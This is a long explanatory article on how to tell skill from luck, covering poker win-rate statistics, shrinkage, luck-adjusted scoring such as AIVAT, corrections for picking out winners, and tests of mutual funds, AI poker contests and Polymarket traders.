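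By one definition, skill outweighs luck in a game once the better player is ahead more than 75% of the time. The threshold comes from assuming that skill decides who comes out ahead with probability π, and that a coin flip decides it otherwise. The better player is then ahead with probability π + (1 − π)/2, which is 75% when π is one half.

They applied this test to their random samples of hands from the best and worst 1% of players. The better group was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands. Playing that many hands at one online table takes about 19 to 25 hours.

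The often-quoted figure of 1,500 hands comes from this comparison, but it applies only to players this far apart. The best and worst tenths needed 6,512 hands. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, halving the gap in win rates quadruples the hands needed. The gap was 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands for the extreme 1% and 10.1 for the extreme tenths, so by this rule the tenths should need (21.2/10.1)², or 4.4, times as many hands, which matches the ratio of 6,512 to 1,471. By the same rule, two regulars whose true rates differ by 2 big blinds per 100 hands would need about 165,000 hands.

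In an expert report for a 2012 court case in New York, Randal Heeb estimated the number at only a few hundred hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues think this is too low because Heeb judged players' styles and their results from the same hands. Someone dealt many strong cards will bet aggressively and also win, so luck can look like a skilful style.

Even between players this far apart, the result of a short session depends mostly on luck. The blog post *Poker Is a Game of Skill* describes an experiment in which 300 people played 60 hands each, with the quality of the cards fixed in advance. The experts did not finish with more money than the average players. If results varied as much as they do in the online games, a player from the best 1% would be ahead of one from the worst 1% after 60 hands only about 55% of the time.

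### The evidence from tournaments

In *Poker Superstars*, Croson, Fishman and Pope (2008) studied 81 tournaments with entry fees of at least $3,000. They could not get lists of everyone who entered, so a player who often reached the last few tables might have entered more events. They therefore looked only at the last 18 players in each tournament and tested whether those players' previous results predicted their finishing order.

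Among poker players in the last 18 of a tournament, those who had reached the last 18 before finished about 0.8 places higher than those who had not. Among golfers in the top 18 of professional events, the difference was 1.4 places, which was not significantly larger. In both games, each previous top-18 finish was associated with finishing about 0.2 places higher. Croson and colleagues concluded that the best poker players differ in skill about as much as the best golfers do.

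But past results explained at most 2.8% of the variation in finishing places in either game. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, also point out that the method can make a risky style look like skill. A player who takes big risks often goes out early, but has a lot of chips on reaching the last 18. A cautious player gets there more often, but with fewer chips. The risky player will then seem better, even if both styles earn the same on average.

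Levitt and Miles had complete entry lists for the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. They used published rankings, earlier titles and the previous year's winnings to classify 720 players as highly skilled before the series began. These players made a profit of 30.5% on their entry fees, while the other 31,776 lost 15.6%. Players as a whole lost 7.5%, because the organisers kept part of the fees.

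This is good evidence of skill because the players were chosen in advance, but the size of the gap depends partly on a few huge prizes. Without the Main Event, the most lucrative tournament, the skilled players' profit falls to 9.8% and the others' loss shrinks to 13.8%. The players on one magazine's list made a 36% profit with the Main Event included and 3% without it.

Levitt and Miles also compared each skilled player with each of the others in the same tournament, and the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. In Major League Baseball, teams that had reached the previous year's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. They suggest that if baseball is a game of skill, poker may be too. But they could compare two poker players only if at least one had won prize money, and a tournament usually lasts days while a baseball game lasts hours. So the two percentages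 don't show that an hour of poker rewards skill as much as an hour of baseball.

### Why no game has a fixed share of skill

Studies seem to disagree about whether poker is mostly skill or mostly luck largely because they measure different things. A two-player poker regular in the top 1% has about a 67% chance of beating one in the bottom 1% in a single match. That is below the 75% threshold for skill to matter more than luck, so luck predominates in one match. Over five matches, the better player has more than a 75% chance of winning at least three.

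Suppose players' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and luck gives each player's result over 100 hands a standard deviation of 85, as in the online data. The variance due to skill is 5² = 25, however many hands they play. The variance due to luck is 85² = 7,225 for a win rate measured over 100 hands, and a tenth of that for one measured over 1,000. Skill's share is the variance due to skill divided by the total variance.

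| Hands per player | Share of skill if true rates have a standard deviation of 5 | Share of skill if it is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 90% |

Anyone who says that a game is "30% skill" therefore has to say over how many rounds, and among which players.

Some courts have recognised that the number of rounds matters. According to Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill*, the judge in the New York case found that skill predominates in poker over a long enough series of games, though not in a single game. German courts treat skat as a game of skill in tournaments of at least 36 rounds. The skat matches that Duersch and colleagues studied had only 3 to 12 rounds.

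Shortening a game also makes it more random. Lambrecht compared ordinary two-player hold'em matches with fast ones, in which players start with a third of the chips and have less time to think. The standard deviation of players' ratings was 22.9 in the ordinary matches and 5.4 in the fast ones. In the fast version, a player in the top 1% has only a 54% chance of beating one in the bottom 1%. Playing fewer hands gives good play less time to affect the result, although Lambrecht could not separate this effect from that of the time pressure.

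Luck also matters more when the players are equally good. If two people have the same true rate, only luck decides which of them does better, however difficult the game is. Duersch and colleagues note that if all chess players were equally good, their method would classify chess as a game of chance.

Bewersdorff describes a game that starts with a random draw. Half the time, the draw settles the winner. Otherwise, the players get their colours at random and play a second game. If this is Go, and the more experienced player always wins it, that player wins 75% of the time overall. If it is a chess endgame with a king and rook against a lone king, whoever has the rook always wins, so each player wins half the time. The second stage is a game of pure skill in both cases, but in the endgame both players already know what to do. The 75% test can therefore show that skill predominates, when the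 better player wins more than 75% of the time, but a lower figure does not prove that luck does.

Professional golf clearly takes skill, but Croson and colleagues could predict very little about the finishing order of the leading 18. Connolly and Rendleman explain in *What It Takes* that in a typical field of 156 professionals, a handful will play far better than usual by chance, so most winners need luck as well as skill. By the end of 2009, Tiger Woods had won 71 of his 239 professional events, or almost 30%, which is remarkably high for golf.

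People often sort themselves into groups of similar ability. Lambrecht found that the ratings of fast-hold'em players were slightly less spread out at $60 tables than at $3.50 tables (4.8 against 5.4), perhaps because only players who are already good choose the higher stakes. When someone moves up to stronger competition, luck should therefore explain more of their results, even if their play has improved.

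The same reasoning applies to investing. Levitt and Miles note that researchers have found little persistence in mutual fund returns. That could mean that fund managers have no skill, or that they are skilled but closely matched.

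## Decide whether the record is long enough, and adjust the estimate

A good poker player can easily be behind after months of play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is small compared with the luck in the game. Most records are too short to show an edge of that size clearly, so we need to know how far off a record could be and what to believe about the player in the meantime.

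### How many hands one player needs

The online results discussed earlier imply that luck gives a player's result over 100 hands a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds at tables averaging six players. Results vary more in two-player matches. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a poker program play a million hands against itself. Its result on a single hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, or 130 per 100 hands. The calculations below use 90 big blinds per 100 hands, a round figure for a table of several players.

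Suppose a player's true win rate is 5 per 100 hands. After 10,000 hands, or 100 blocks of 100, the standard error is 90/√100 = 9. Breaking even is 5/9 = 0.56 standard errors below the true rate, so the player has a 29% chance of being behind.

| Hands played | Standard error (per 100 hands) | Chance of being behind, true rate +5 | Chance of being behind, true rate +2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 43% | 47% |
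| 10,000 | 9.0 | 29% | 39% |
| 50,000 | 4.0 | 11% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 4% | 19% |
| 250,000 | 1.8 | 0.3% | 8% |

For a win rate of 5 to be two standard errors above zero, the standard error has to fall to 2.5. That takes (90/2.5)² = 1,296 blocks, or about 130,000 hands. At 60 to 80 hands an hour on one table, this is 1,600 to 2,200 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Even then, only half of players with this true rate would have a record at least two standard errors above zero, because a record is as likely to fall short of the true rate as to exceed it. For an 80% chance of such a record, a player needs about 260,000 hands.

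These numbers are far higher than the 1,500 hands after which skill outweighs chance, because that figure comes from comparing the best and worst 1% of players, whose win rates differ by far more than 5. A player with a true rate of 5 needs about 15,000 hands to have a 75% chance of being ahead. Getting two standard errors above zero takes nearly nine times as many hands.

If a player tends to play badly after a big loss, hands aren't independent and the formula underestimates the standard error. A safer estimate treats each week as a single result and divides the standard deviation of the weekly win rates by the square root of the number of weeks. This works if the player plays about the same number of hands each week and a bad spell rarely lasts into the next week.

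A long record can also be out of date. The player who needs 130,000 hands may take several years to play them, and by then both the player and the opponents will have changed. The early hands may be a poor guide to how the player would do today.

People also make a record look more convincing by choosing when to stop counting. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard for poker programs with no real edge. Someone who kept checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopped at the first favourable moment found an edge 61% of the time. A poker player who stops to judge their results because they have just reached a new high is doing much the same.

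The simplest remedy is to choose the number of hands in advance. The other is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that you can check them after every hand and stop at any time. At best, the intervals that Li and colleagues mainly use are about 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones, so they need about 2.4 times as many hands to reach the same precision. The guarantee is also only approximate. When Li and colleagues replayed real hands, the intervals missed the true average about 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

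### Shrink the record towards the group average

We don't have to wait for 130,000 hands before estimating a player's true rate. We can combine a short record with what we know about other players:

weight = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + squared standard error of the record)

estimate = group average + weight × (record − group average)

Suppose players' true rates average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and one player has won 20 per 100 over 10,000 hands. The variance of true rates is 5² = 25 and the squared standard error of the player's record is 9² = 81, so the weight on the record is 25/(25 + 81), or 0.24. The best estimate of the player's true rate is therefore 0.24 × 20, or about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

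The record is 2.2 standard errors above zero, so it would pass the usual test for a real edge, but that doesn't make it a good estimate of the size of the edge. If true rates follow a bell curve, the estimate of +5 has a standard deviation of about 4.4, and there is still a 14% chance that the player loses in the long run.

Shrinkage has the same effect as adding imaginary hands, played at the group's average rate, to the record. The number added is the record length at which the weight reaches one half, here 8,100/25 = 324 blocks, or 32,400 hands. The player won 2,000 big blinds in 10,000 hands. Spread over 42,400 hands, that is 4.7 per 100, the same answer as before. The weight is 3% for a record of 1,000 hands and 76% for one of 100,000.

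The choice of group can matter as much as the weight. All players together average zero before the site takes its commission, which cost them an average of 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands in the online data. If the player's +20 was measured after commission, and we know nothing else about the player, the estimate is −6.6 + 0.236 × 26.6 = −0.3, or about break-even. This is probably too low, because Potter van Loon and colleagues found that people who play a lot of hands do better than average.

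We can also check the formula against their data. They took everyone who had played at least 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hands and used results from the first half of each minimum to predict results in the second half. The slope of the prediction is the share of a difference between two players in the first half that remains in the second. It should roughly equal the weight.

| Hands in each stretch | Players | Slope in the data | Weight if true rates have a standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation that would give the slope in the data |
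|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,991 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 | 7,340 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3,464 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 3.6 |

The last two columns use a standard deviation of 85 for luck. A spread of 5 is about right in the middle row, but too small in the first row and too large in the last. This is probably because people who lose heavily stop playing, so those who last for 20,000 hands are more alike. We should therefore estimate the spread from players with a similar amount of experience. For someone who wins 20 per 100 in their first 10,000 hands, the fitted line predicts 3.8 + 0.152 × 20 = 6.8 per 100 in the next 10,000, before commission.

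Knowing how a person plays improves the estimate a little. Players who were one standard deviation tighter than average, meaning they voluntarily put money in on fewer hands, tended to win about 2 big blinds more per 100 hands in the following half-year. Players who were one standard deviation more aggressive tended to win about 1 more. A few thousand hands are enough to measure these habits quite accurately, so we can shrink a player's record towards the average for people with a similar style.

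Even so, playing style, past results and the other measures together explained only 3.3% of the variation in players' later win rates, mainly because those rates contain so much luck. Potter van Loon and colleagues then sorted the players into 100 groups by past results and pooled each group's hands, about 2.1 million per group in the first half-year. Past win rate alone explained 67% of the variation in the groups' later win rates, compared with 2% for individual players.

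### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration of shrinkage is in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), by the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris. They took the batting averages (hits divided by at-bats) of 18 Major League players after each had batted 45 times in the 1970 season, and tried to predict how the players would do for the rest of the season.

The 18 averages differed only slightly more than luck alone would make them differ, so there is little reason to expect each player to carry on at the same rate. The group's average was 0.265, so the variance due to luck over 45 at-bats is 0.265 × 0.735/45, or about 0.00433. The squared differences between the players' averages and 0.265 added up to 0.0824. The weight on each player's own record is then 1 − (15 × 0.00433)/0.0824 = 0.212, where 15 is the number of players minus three. This calculation estimates the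 spread of true rates from the records, so we don't need to know it in advance.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

The shrunk estimate was closer than the raw average to the later result for 16 of the 18 players. Shrinking reduced the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022, a factor of 3.5.

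The paradox in the title is a theorem that Charles Stein proved in the 1950s. Under standard assumptions, shrinking four or more averages towards their common mean gives a lower expected total error than leaving them unchanged, whatever the true rates are. This holds even if the averages are unrelated, though shrinking will then usually help very little.

The theorem applies only to the total error across all the players, and shrinking can make the estimate for an individual worse. Clemente's shrunken estimate was too low by 0.052, while his raw average was too high by slightly more. He had already won four batting titles, so a better method would have shrunk his average towards his own past results, or those of other outstanding hitters, instead of the average of these 18 players.

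### Why people skip this step

People usually predict that someone will do about as well as they just did. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave subjects written descriptions of a student teacher's single practice lesson. Some subjects rated the lesson relative to other people's, and others predicted how good the teacher would be, relative to others, five years later. The two groups gave essentially the same ratings, although one lesson is a poor guide to someone's teaching five years later.

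If ratings of a lesson have a correlation of 0.3 with teaching ability five years later, a teacher whose lesson was rated higher than 95% of the others should be better than about 69% of teachers in five years. The lesson was 1.64 standard deviations above average, so the prediction should be 0.3 times that, or about 0.49 standard deviations above average.

In another experiment in the same article, subjects predicted students' grades from their rank on one of three measures: grades, a test of mental concentration, or a test of sense of humour. Rank on grades almost determines the answer, but the two tests are much weaker predictors, so predictions based on them should have stayed much closer to the average. Instead, predictions from the concentration test were nearly as extreme as those from grades, and even those from sense of humour varied far too much.

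Experience doesn't seem to teach people to expect regression to the mean. The flight instructors who thought praise made their trainees worse had seen the effect hundreds of times. If a trainee's landings were independent of one another, a landing in the best tenth would be followed by a worse one 95% of the time, and a landing in the worst tenth would be followed by a better one just as often.

### Remove the luck that can be measured

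Shrinkage allows for the luck in a record without removing it. In some games we know exactly which chance events occurred, and can subtract part of their effect before taking the average.

The simplest luck adjustment in poker applies when a player has bet all their money and there are still cards to come. In the earlier example, the player with a pair of aces had a 35/44 (about 80%) chance of winning a $300 pot before the last card. A luck-adjusted score credits the player with that share of the pot, about $239, whatever the last card is. It adds $239 to the player's result if they lose and subtracts $61 if they win. On average these corrections cancel out, so over a long record the adjusted win rate approaches the same true rate as the unadjusted one, but with less noise. The method doesn't correct for luck earlier in the hand, such as being dealt kings when an opponent has aces.

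A second method is to play every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that each side gets the same good and bad cards. Softmax does this on a ladder where poker programs compete. How much it helps depends on how closely the two results mirror each other. If their correlation is −0.5, the pair is as informative as four ordinary hands. The results never mirror each other perfectly, because players who bet differently win or lose different amounts with the same cards. Programs can replay a deal without remembering it, but a match between people needs teammates in separate rooms.

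A method called MIVAT extends the first correction to every card dealt. It uses a value function to estimate how much a player can expect to win from any point in the hand. After each card, it adjusts the player's result by adding the average value over all the cards that could have been dealt and subtracting the value after the card that was dealt. These corrections average zero even if the value function is poor, but a poor one removes less luck.

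AIVAT, Burch and colleagues' method, does two more things, both of which require knowing one player's exact strategy. Good poker players sometimes choose at random, for example by bluffing with a hand one time in three. If we know the probabilities, we can correct for a lucky choice as we do for a lucky card. AIVAT also averages over all the cards the known player could have held, given how they bet. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way in each case, so one real hand provides evidence about many hypothetical ones. The method doesn't correct for the opponent's decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

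Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands that their program played against itself. The last column gives the number of hands needed for a true rate of 5 per 100 to be two standard errors above zero.

| Method | Standard deviation per 100 hands | Reduction | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 130 | – | 270,000 |
| MIVAT | 106 | 18% | 181,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary hands | 80 | 38% | 103,000 |
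| AIVAT | 40 | 69% | 26,000 |

The reduction depends heavily on the value function. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, Burch and colleagues could calculate values almost perfectly, and AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when a program played itself. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the same values were less accurate and the reduction was 75%. Better value functions have since improved the results for full-size poker. Li and colleagues examined 71,439 two-player hands by AI models and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54, with a range of 24 to 86 across individual runs, compared with a factor of about 10 in the table.

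Reducing variance can save a lot of money. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses a version of AIVAT that cuts the variance by a factor of about 30, so 5,000 hands are about as informative as 150,000. Running a leading AI model for 150,000 hands would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000.

An ordinary player can't get most of this benefit, because nobody knows the exact probabilities behind a person's choices. Without them, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT, which cuts the number of hands needed by only about a third. A person who plays against a program can do better if the program's strategy is known. In two-player poker one side's winnings are the other's losses, so a more precise score for the program is also a more precise score for the person.

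A luck-adjusted record still needs shrinking, though by less. With a standard deviation of 40 and a spread of 5 in true rates, the weight on a record of 10,000 hands is 61%.

### Fix the adjustment in advance

A luck-adjusted score can reverse the apparent result of a match. Pluribus, a poker program, lost chips overall in a 10,000-hand experiment against professionals. But *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that AIVAT, which adjusts for luck, showed Pluribus was better than its human opponents. Someone who trusts the chip count might suspect that the program's makers had explained away a defeat.

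Kim and Sandholm agree with the original finding, but they show how an adjustment could be abused. They tuned a value function on the Pluribus hands to minimize the variance of the adjusted scores. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, though professionals consider 10 immense. They cannot all have won, since one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm then tuned the function to make each player look like a winner, and again to make each look like a loser, and got overwhelming statistical significance both times.

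The corrections average zero only if the value function doesn't depend on the hands it is used to adjust. Kim and Sandholm therefore recommend finalizing the function before anyone sees the data. Li and colleagues show that this is slightly stricter than necessary, because the function can keep learning during a match as long as it scores each hand using only what it learned from earlier hands.

Anyone who adjusts results for luck should apply the same rule to good and bad results. A trader who removes "unlucky" losses after seeing them but keeps the lucky gains can make almost any record look good.

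Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands on which the value function was uncertain reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%. But this may bias the result, because the player may have done better or worse on those hands than on the others.

### Can a contest between AI programs support its ranking?

Long matches between people and programs show that the arithmetic above is realistic. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 130, the standard error is 4.6, so the margin was about two standard errors. Professionals consider that margin huge, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

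Many contests are much shorter. In PokerBattle.ai, nine AI models played no-limit hold'em for five days with blinds of $10 and $20. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won by playing the most consistent game. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists o3 first, with a profit of $36,691 over 3,799 hands, then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and xAI's Grok with $28,796.

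These profits equal 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands. If each model's results have a standard deviation of 90 big blinds per 100 hands from luck, the standard error of each win rate is about 15, and the standard error of the difference between any two is at least 21. The 4-point gap between first and second place could therefore easily be due to chance. A true gap of that size would reach two standard errors only after each model had played about 400,000 hands.

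The match does support some weaker conclusions. The leader finished more than three standard errors above zero, so it probably had a real edge over these opponents. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, at a rate of about 130 big blinds per 100 hands, which is far too much to blame on luck.

Provost and colleagues designed a better test. Each model played 5,000 hands against the same strong program, and AIVAT removed much of the luck.

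| Model | Luck-adjusted win rate per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 |

The test clearly shows that the newer models play much better than GPT-4. It is also fairly good evidence that the leader is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the gap is 2.7 standard errors. The test can't rank the top five. GPT-5.4 finished 1.8 behind GPT-5.3, but the standard error of that difference is √(3.0² + 3.7²) = 4.8, so this is no reason to think OpenAI's model got worse at poker.

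If the true gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is 1.8, each would need to play about 140,000 hands for the gap to reach two standard errors, even with the luck adjustment. Their 5,000-hand runs cost $1,041 and $1,915, so the longer test would cost about $83,000.

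## Allow for having picked out the winners

We usually notice a player, trader or forecaster because their results are good, so the person we assess often has the best record of many. That record is then weaker evidence of skill than the same record from someone we chose beforehand.

Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each build up a record. About 50 of them will pass a test that each has a 5% chance of passing, and the best will be about 3.2 standard errors above average. Each person has only about a 1 in 1,450 chance of doing that well, but in a group of 1,000 at least one person will about half the time. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard errors above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If the 1,000 are poker players who break even in the long run and have each played 10,000 hands, the standard error is 9 big blinds per 100 hands, and the leader will have won about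 29 per 100, nearly six times what a strong professional can expect.

How much to allow for selection depends on how many people would have caught our attention if they had done well, including those who gave up. A fund company that starts ten funds, closes the eight worst and advertises the other two is showing us the best two of ten. One person can do the same by trying 20 trading strategies on old prices and presenting only the most profitable.

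Shrinking towards the average of everyone who took part already allows for this selection. If the players' true rates vary as much as in the earlier example, the weight on a record of 10,000 hands is 0.24. The best of 1,000 records will be about 33 per 100, and we should expect that player's true rate to be about 8, which is still excellent.

### Three ways to correct for the number of people

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is a stricter threshold. If we test 1,000 people and want only a 5% chance that anyone passes by luck, we can divide 5% by 1,000 and require a p-value below 0.00005, or about 3.9 standard errors. But most skilled people will also fail this test unless their records are very long.

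A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky people among those who pass. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method ranks everyone from the lowest p-value to the highest. To hold the rate at 10% among 1,000 people, we look for the last person on the list whose p-value is at most 10% × rank/1,000, and accept that person and everyone above them. For example, if the 20th person has a p-value of 0.002, the first 20 all pass, because chance would give only about 2 people a p-value that low.

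The table applies these rules to 1,000 hypothetical poker players, of whom 100 have a true win rate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and 900 break even. The standard deviation due to luck is 90 big blinds per 100 hands.

| Hands per player | Skilled and unskilled players who pass a 5% test | Who pass with a false discovery rate of 10% | Who pass with the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 and 45 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
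| 100,000 | 54 and 45 | 9 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 and 45 | 100 and 10 | 95 and 0 |

After 10,000 hands, about three quarters of the players who pass the ordinary test are lucky rather than skilled, and nobody passes under the stricter rules. No threshold can separate the skilled players from the lucky ones in records that short.

The third correction is to collect a second period of results and look only at the people who passed the first time. After 100,000 hands, 99 players pass the ordinary test. If they each play another 100,000, about 32 will pass again, and 30 of those will be skilled. The second test works because its results played no part in choosing the players. This method takes twice as many hands, and it fails if we choose a different second period after seeing the results of the first choice.

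### What happened to the best mutual funds

Researchers have tested these corrections on mutual funds for decades because thousands of funds publish their returns. The usual measure is alpha, a fund's average return beyond what it would have earned from its exposure to the market and to well-known types of shares.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, sorted US share funds into ten groups each January by their return in the previous year, then followed each group for a year. The data covered 1,892 funds from 1962 to 1993, including funds that had closed, because leaving those out would have made the average fund look better than it was.

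The previous year's top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year, but most of that gap had explanations other than skill. The kinds of shares the funds held accounted for 4.6 points, mainly because shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while. A fund that happened to own last year's winners therefore did well for a second year without choosing anything new. Lower fees explained another 0.7 points and lower trading costs about 1 point. The remaining persistence was mainly among the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

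In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) compared the whole range of results with what luck would produce. They estimated each fund's alpha from monthly returns between 1984 and 2006 and subtracted it from those returns, which left imaginary funds with the same ups and downs but no skill. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's alpha and its t-statistic (the alpha divided by its standard error). They did this 10,000 times, using the same random months for every fund in each run, so funds that tend to rise and fall together still did so.

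If some managers are skilled, the best real funds should have higher t-statistics than the best funds in the simulations. Fama and French found few funds whose managers had enough skill to cover what they charged, so investors kept little of the benefit. When they added the fees back, both the best and the worst funds were further from average than luck could explain. The results fitted true alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, about one manager in six beats the market by more than 1.25 points a year before fees.

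In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) used false discovery rates to estimate how many funds were skilled. Funds with a true alpha of zero have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the p-values of very good and very bad funds are mostly near 0. The number of high p-values can therefore be used to estimate how many funds have zero alpha. Suppose 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. That range covers 40% of the scale, so there should be about 300/0.4 = 750 zero-alpha funds. In a two-sided test at the 10% level, 5% of these, or about 38, will look significantly good by luck. If 40 funds look significantly good, only about two of them are likely to be skilled.

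They applied the method to 2,076 funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that, after costs, 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. The share with positive alpha was 14.4% in 1990, so skilled funds seem to have nearly disappeared over the following 16 years.

These methods miss many skilled funds, though later studies dispute how many. A skilled fund with a short or noisy record often has a high p-value, so Barras and colleagues' method counts it as a zero-alpha fund. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, which would matter a great deal to investors, and found that the method classed 65% of them as having none. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied that the figure falls to 32% with different assumptions and returns up to 2018.

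Harvey and Liu (2022) found a similar weakness in Fama and French's simulations. In a random draw, a fund with a short history can end up with only a few months of returns, which can produce an extreme t-statistic. The simulations therefore exaggerate the effect of luck, and they can miss funds with large true alphas. Harvey and Liu also criticised Kosowski, Timmermann, Wermers and White (2006), which had found skilled managers, because its method too often finds skill when there is none.

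Researchers also dispute whether alpha measures skill at all. Berk and Green argued in 2004 that investors keep giving money to a good manager until the fund is too large to beat the market, so a skilled manager's investors may earn nothing extra. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) therefore multiplied each fund's excess return before fees by its size, to measure how much money the manager took from the market. The average fund gained about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers persisted for as long as ten years. So an investor choosing funds by their past returns is probably wasting effort, but that doesn't mean the managers differ only in luck.

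### Testing 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. A public blockchain records every trade, so researchers can see the losing accounts as well as the winning ones. Edelstein (2026) reports a study of 1.4 million users in which 70.8% were behind and the top 1% had taken 84% of all gains. Expert trading could concentrate profits this much, but so could a few large, lucky bets.

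Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, using 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades from 2023 to 2025. Their test resembles the permutation test for streaks, but it reverses bets at random instead of shuffling their order. As Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes it, the test of one account works like this:

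1. Group the account's trades by event, so that linked bets such as "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" stay together.
2. For each event, toss a coin to decide whether to keep the trades as they were or reverse them. Reversing turns each purchase into a sale at the same price and time, so a profit becomes an equal loss.
3. Add up the account's profit over all its events.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 simulated totals.
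5. The p-value is the share of simulated totals that are at least as high as the real one. Below 5%, the account is a "skilled winner". Above 95%, it is an "unskilled loser". The rest are "lucky winners" if they made money and "unlucky losers" if they did not.

Suppose two accounts have each made $1,000 from eight events. The first won $1,700 on one event and lost $100 on each of the others. Whenever the coin keeps the big win as a win, the simulated total is at least $1,000, so the p-value is 50%. The second won $150 on seven events and lost $50 on one. Only 2 of the 256 possible combinations give a total that high, so its p-value is 0.8%. The two accounts would tie in a ranking by profit, but only the second is good evidence of skill.

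Gomez-Cram and colleagues classed 3.14% of accounts (54,477) as skilled winners, 29.0% as lucky winners, 61.4% as unlucky losers and 6.4% as unskilled losers. The skilled winners and the market makers (the 0.1% of accounts that continually offer to buy and sell) together took over 30% of the gains, and the lucky winners took nearly all the rest.

The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners by profit beat their random simulations. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Among accounts classed as skilled on one set of events, 44% were classed as skilled again on another, compared with about 10% in a parallel test of mutual funds.

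The 3.14% is a share of all accounts, including those with records too short to pass the test, so it doesn't measure how common skill is. An account that has bet on only four events cannot pass, because even if it wins all four, one random combination in 16 does as well. If every account had a long record, luck alone would put about 5% of them in the skilled group. The 44% is therefore better evidence of skill, since luck would rarely produce the same label twice. Gomez-Cram estimates in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently, but 44% of 3.14% is only 1.4%. The true figure could be higher, because some skilled accounts will fail the second test through bad luck.

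The 44% also has weaknesses. It does not show that skill lasts, because Gomez-Cram and colleagues chose the second set of events at random, not from a later period. Random selection can also put closely related events, such as the results in neighbouring states, on opposite sides of the split.

Reversing bets at random can also make a habit look like skill. An account that pays a fair price of 95 cents for a near-certain contract on each of 20 unrelated events has a 36% chance of winning all 20. If it does, only about one simulation in a million will match it, so the test will label it skilled. It then has the same 36% chance of earning the label again on the next 20 events. Betting against unlikely events is an easy habit to fall into on a site where about three quarters of yes-or-no questions end in no. Part of the 44% may therefore come from accounts that buy favourites and have not yet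 had their rare large loss.

### Skill or inside information

Nechepurenko's main criticism is that the test cannot show where an account's success came from. A bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller and an official trading on state secrets can all qualify as skilled winners. About 89% of the trading is on sport, politics and cryptocurrency, which reward different kinds of knowledge, and Nechepurenko recommends testing each category separately.

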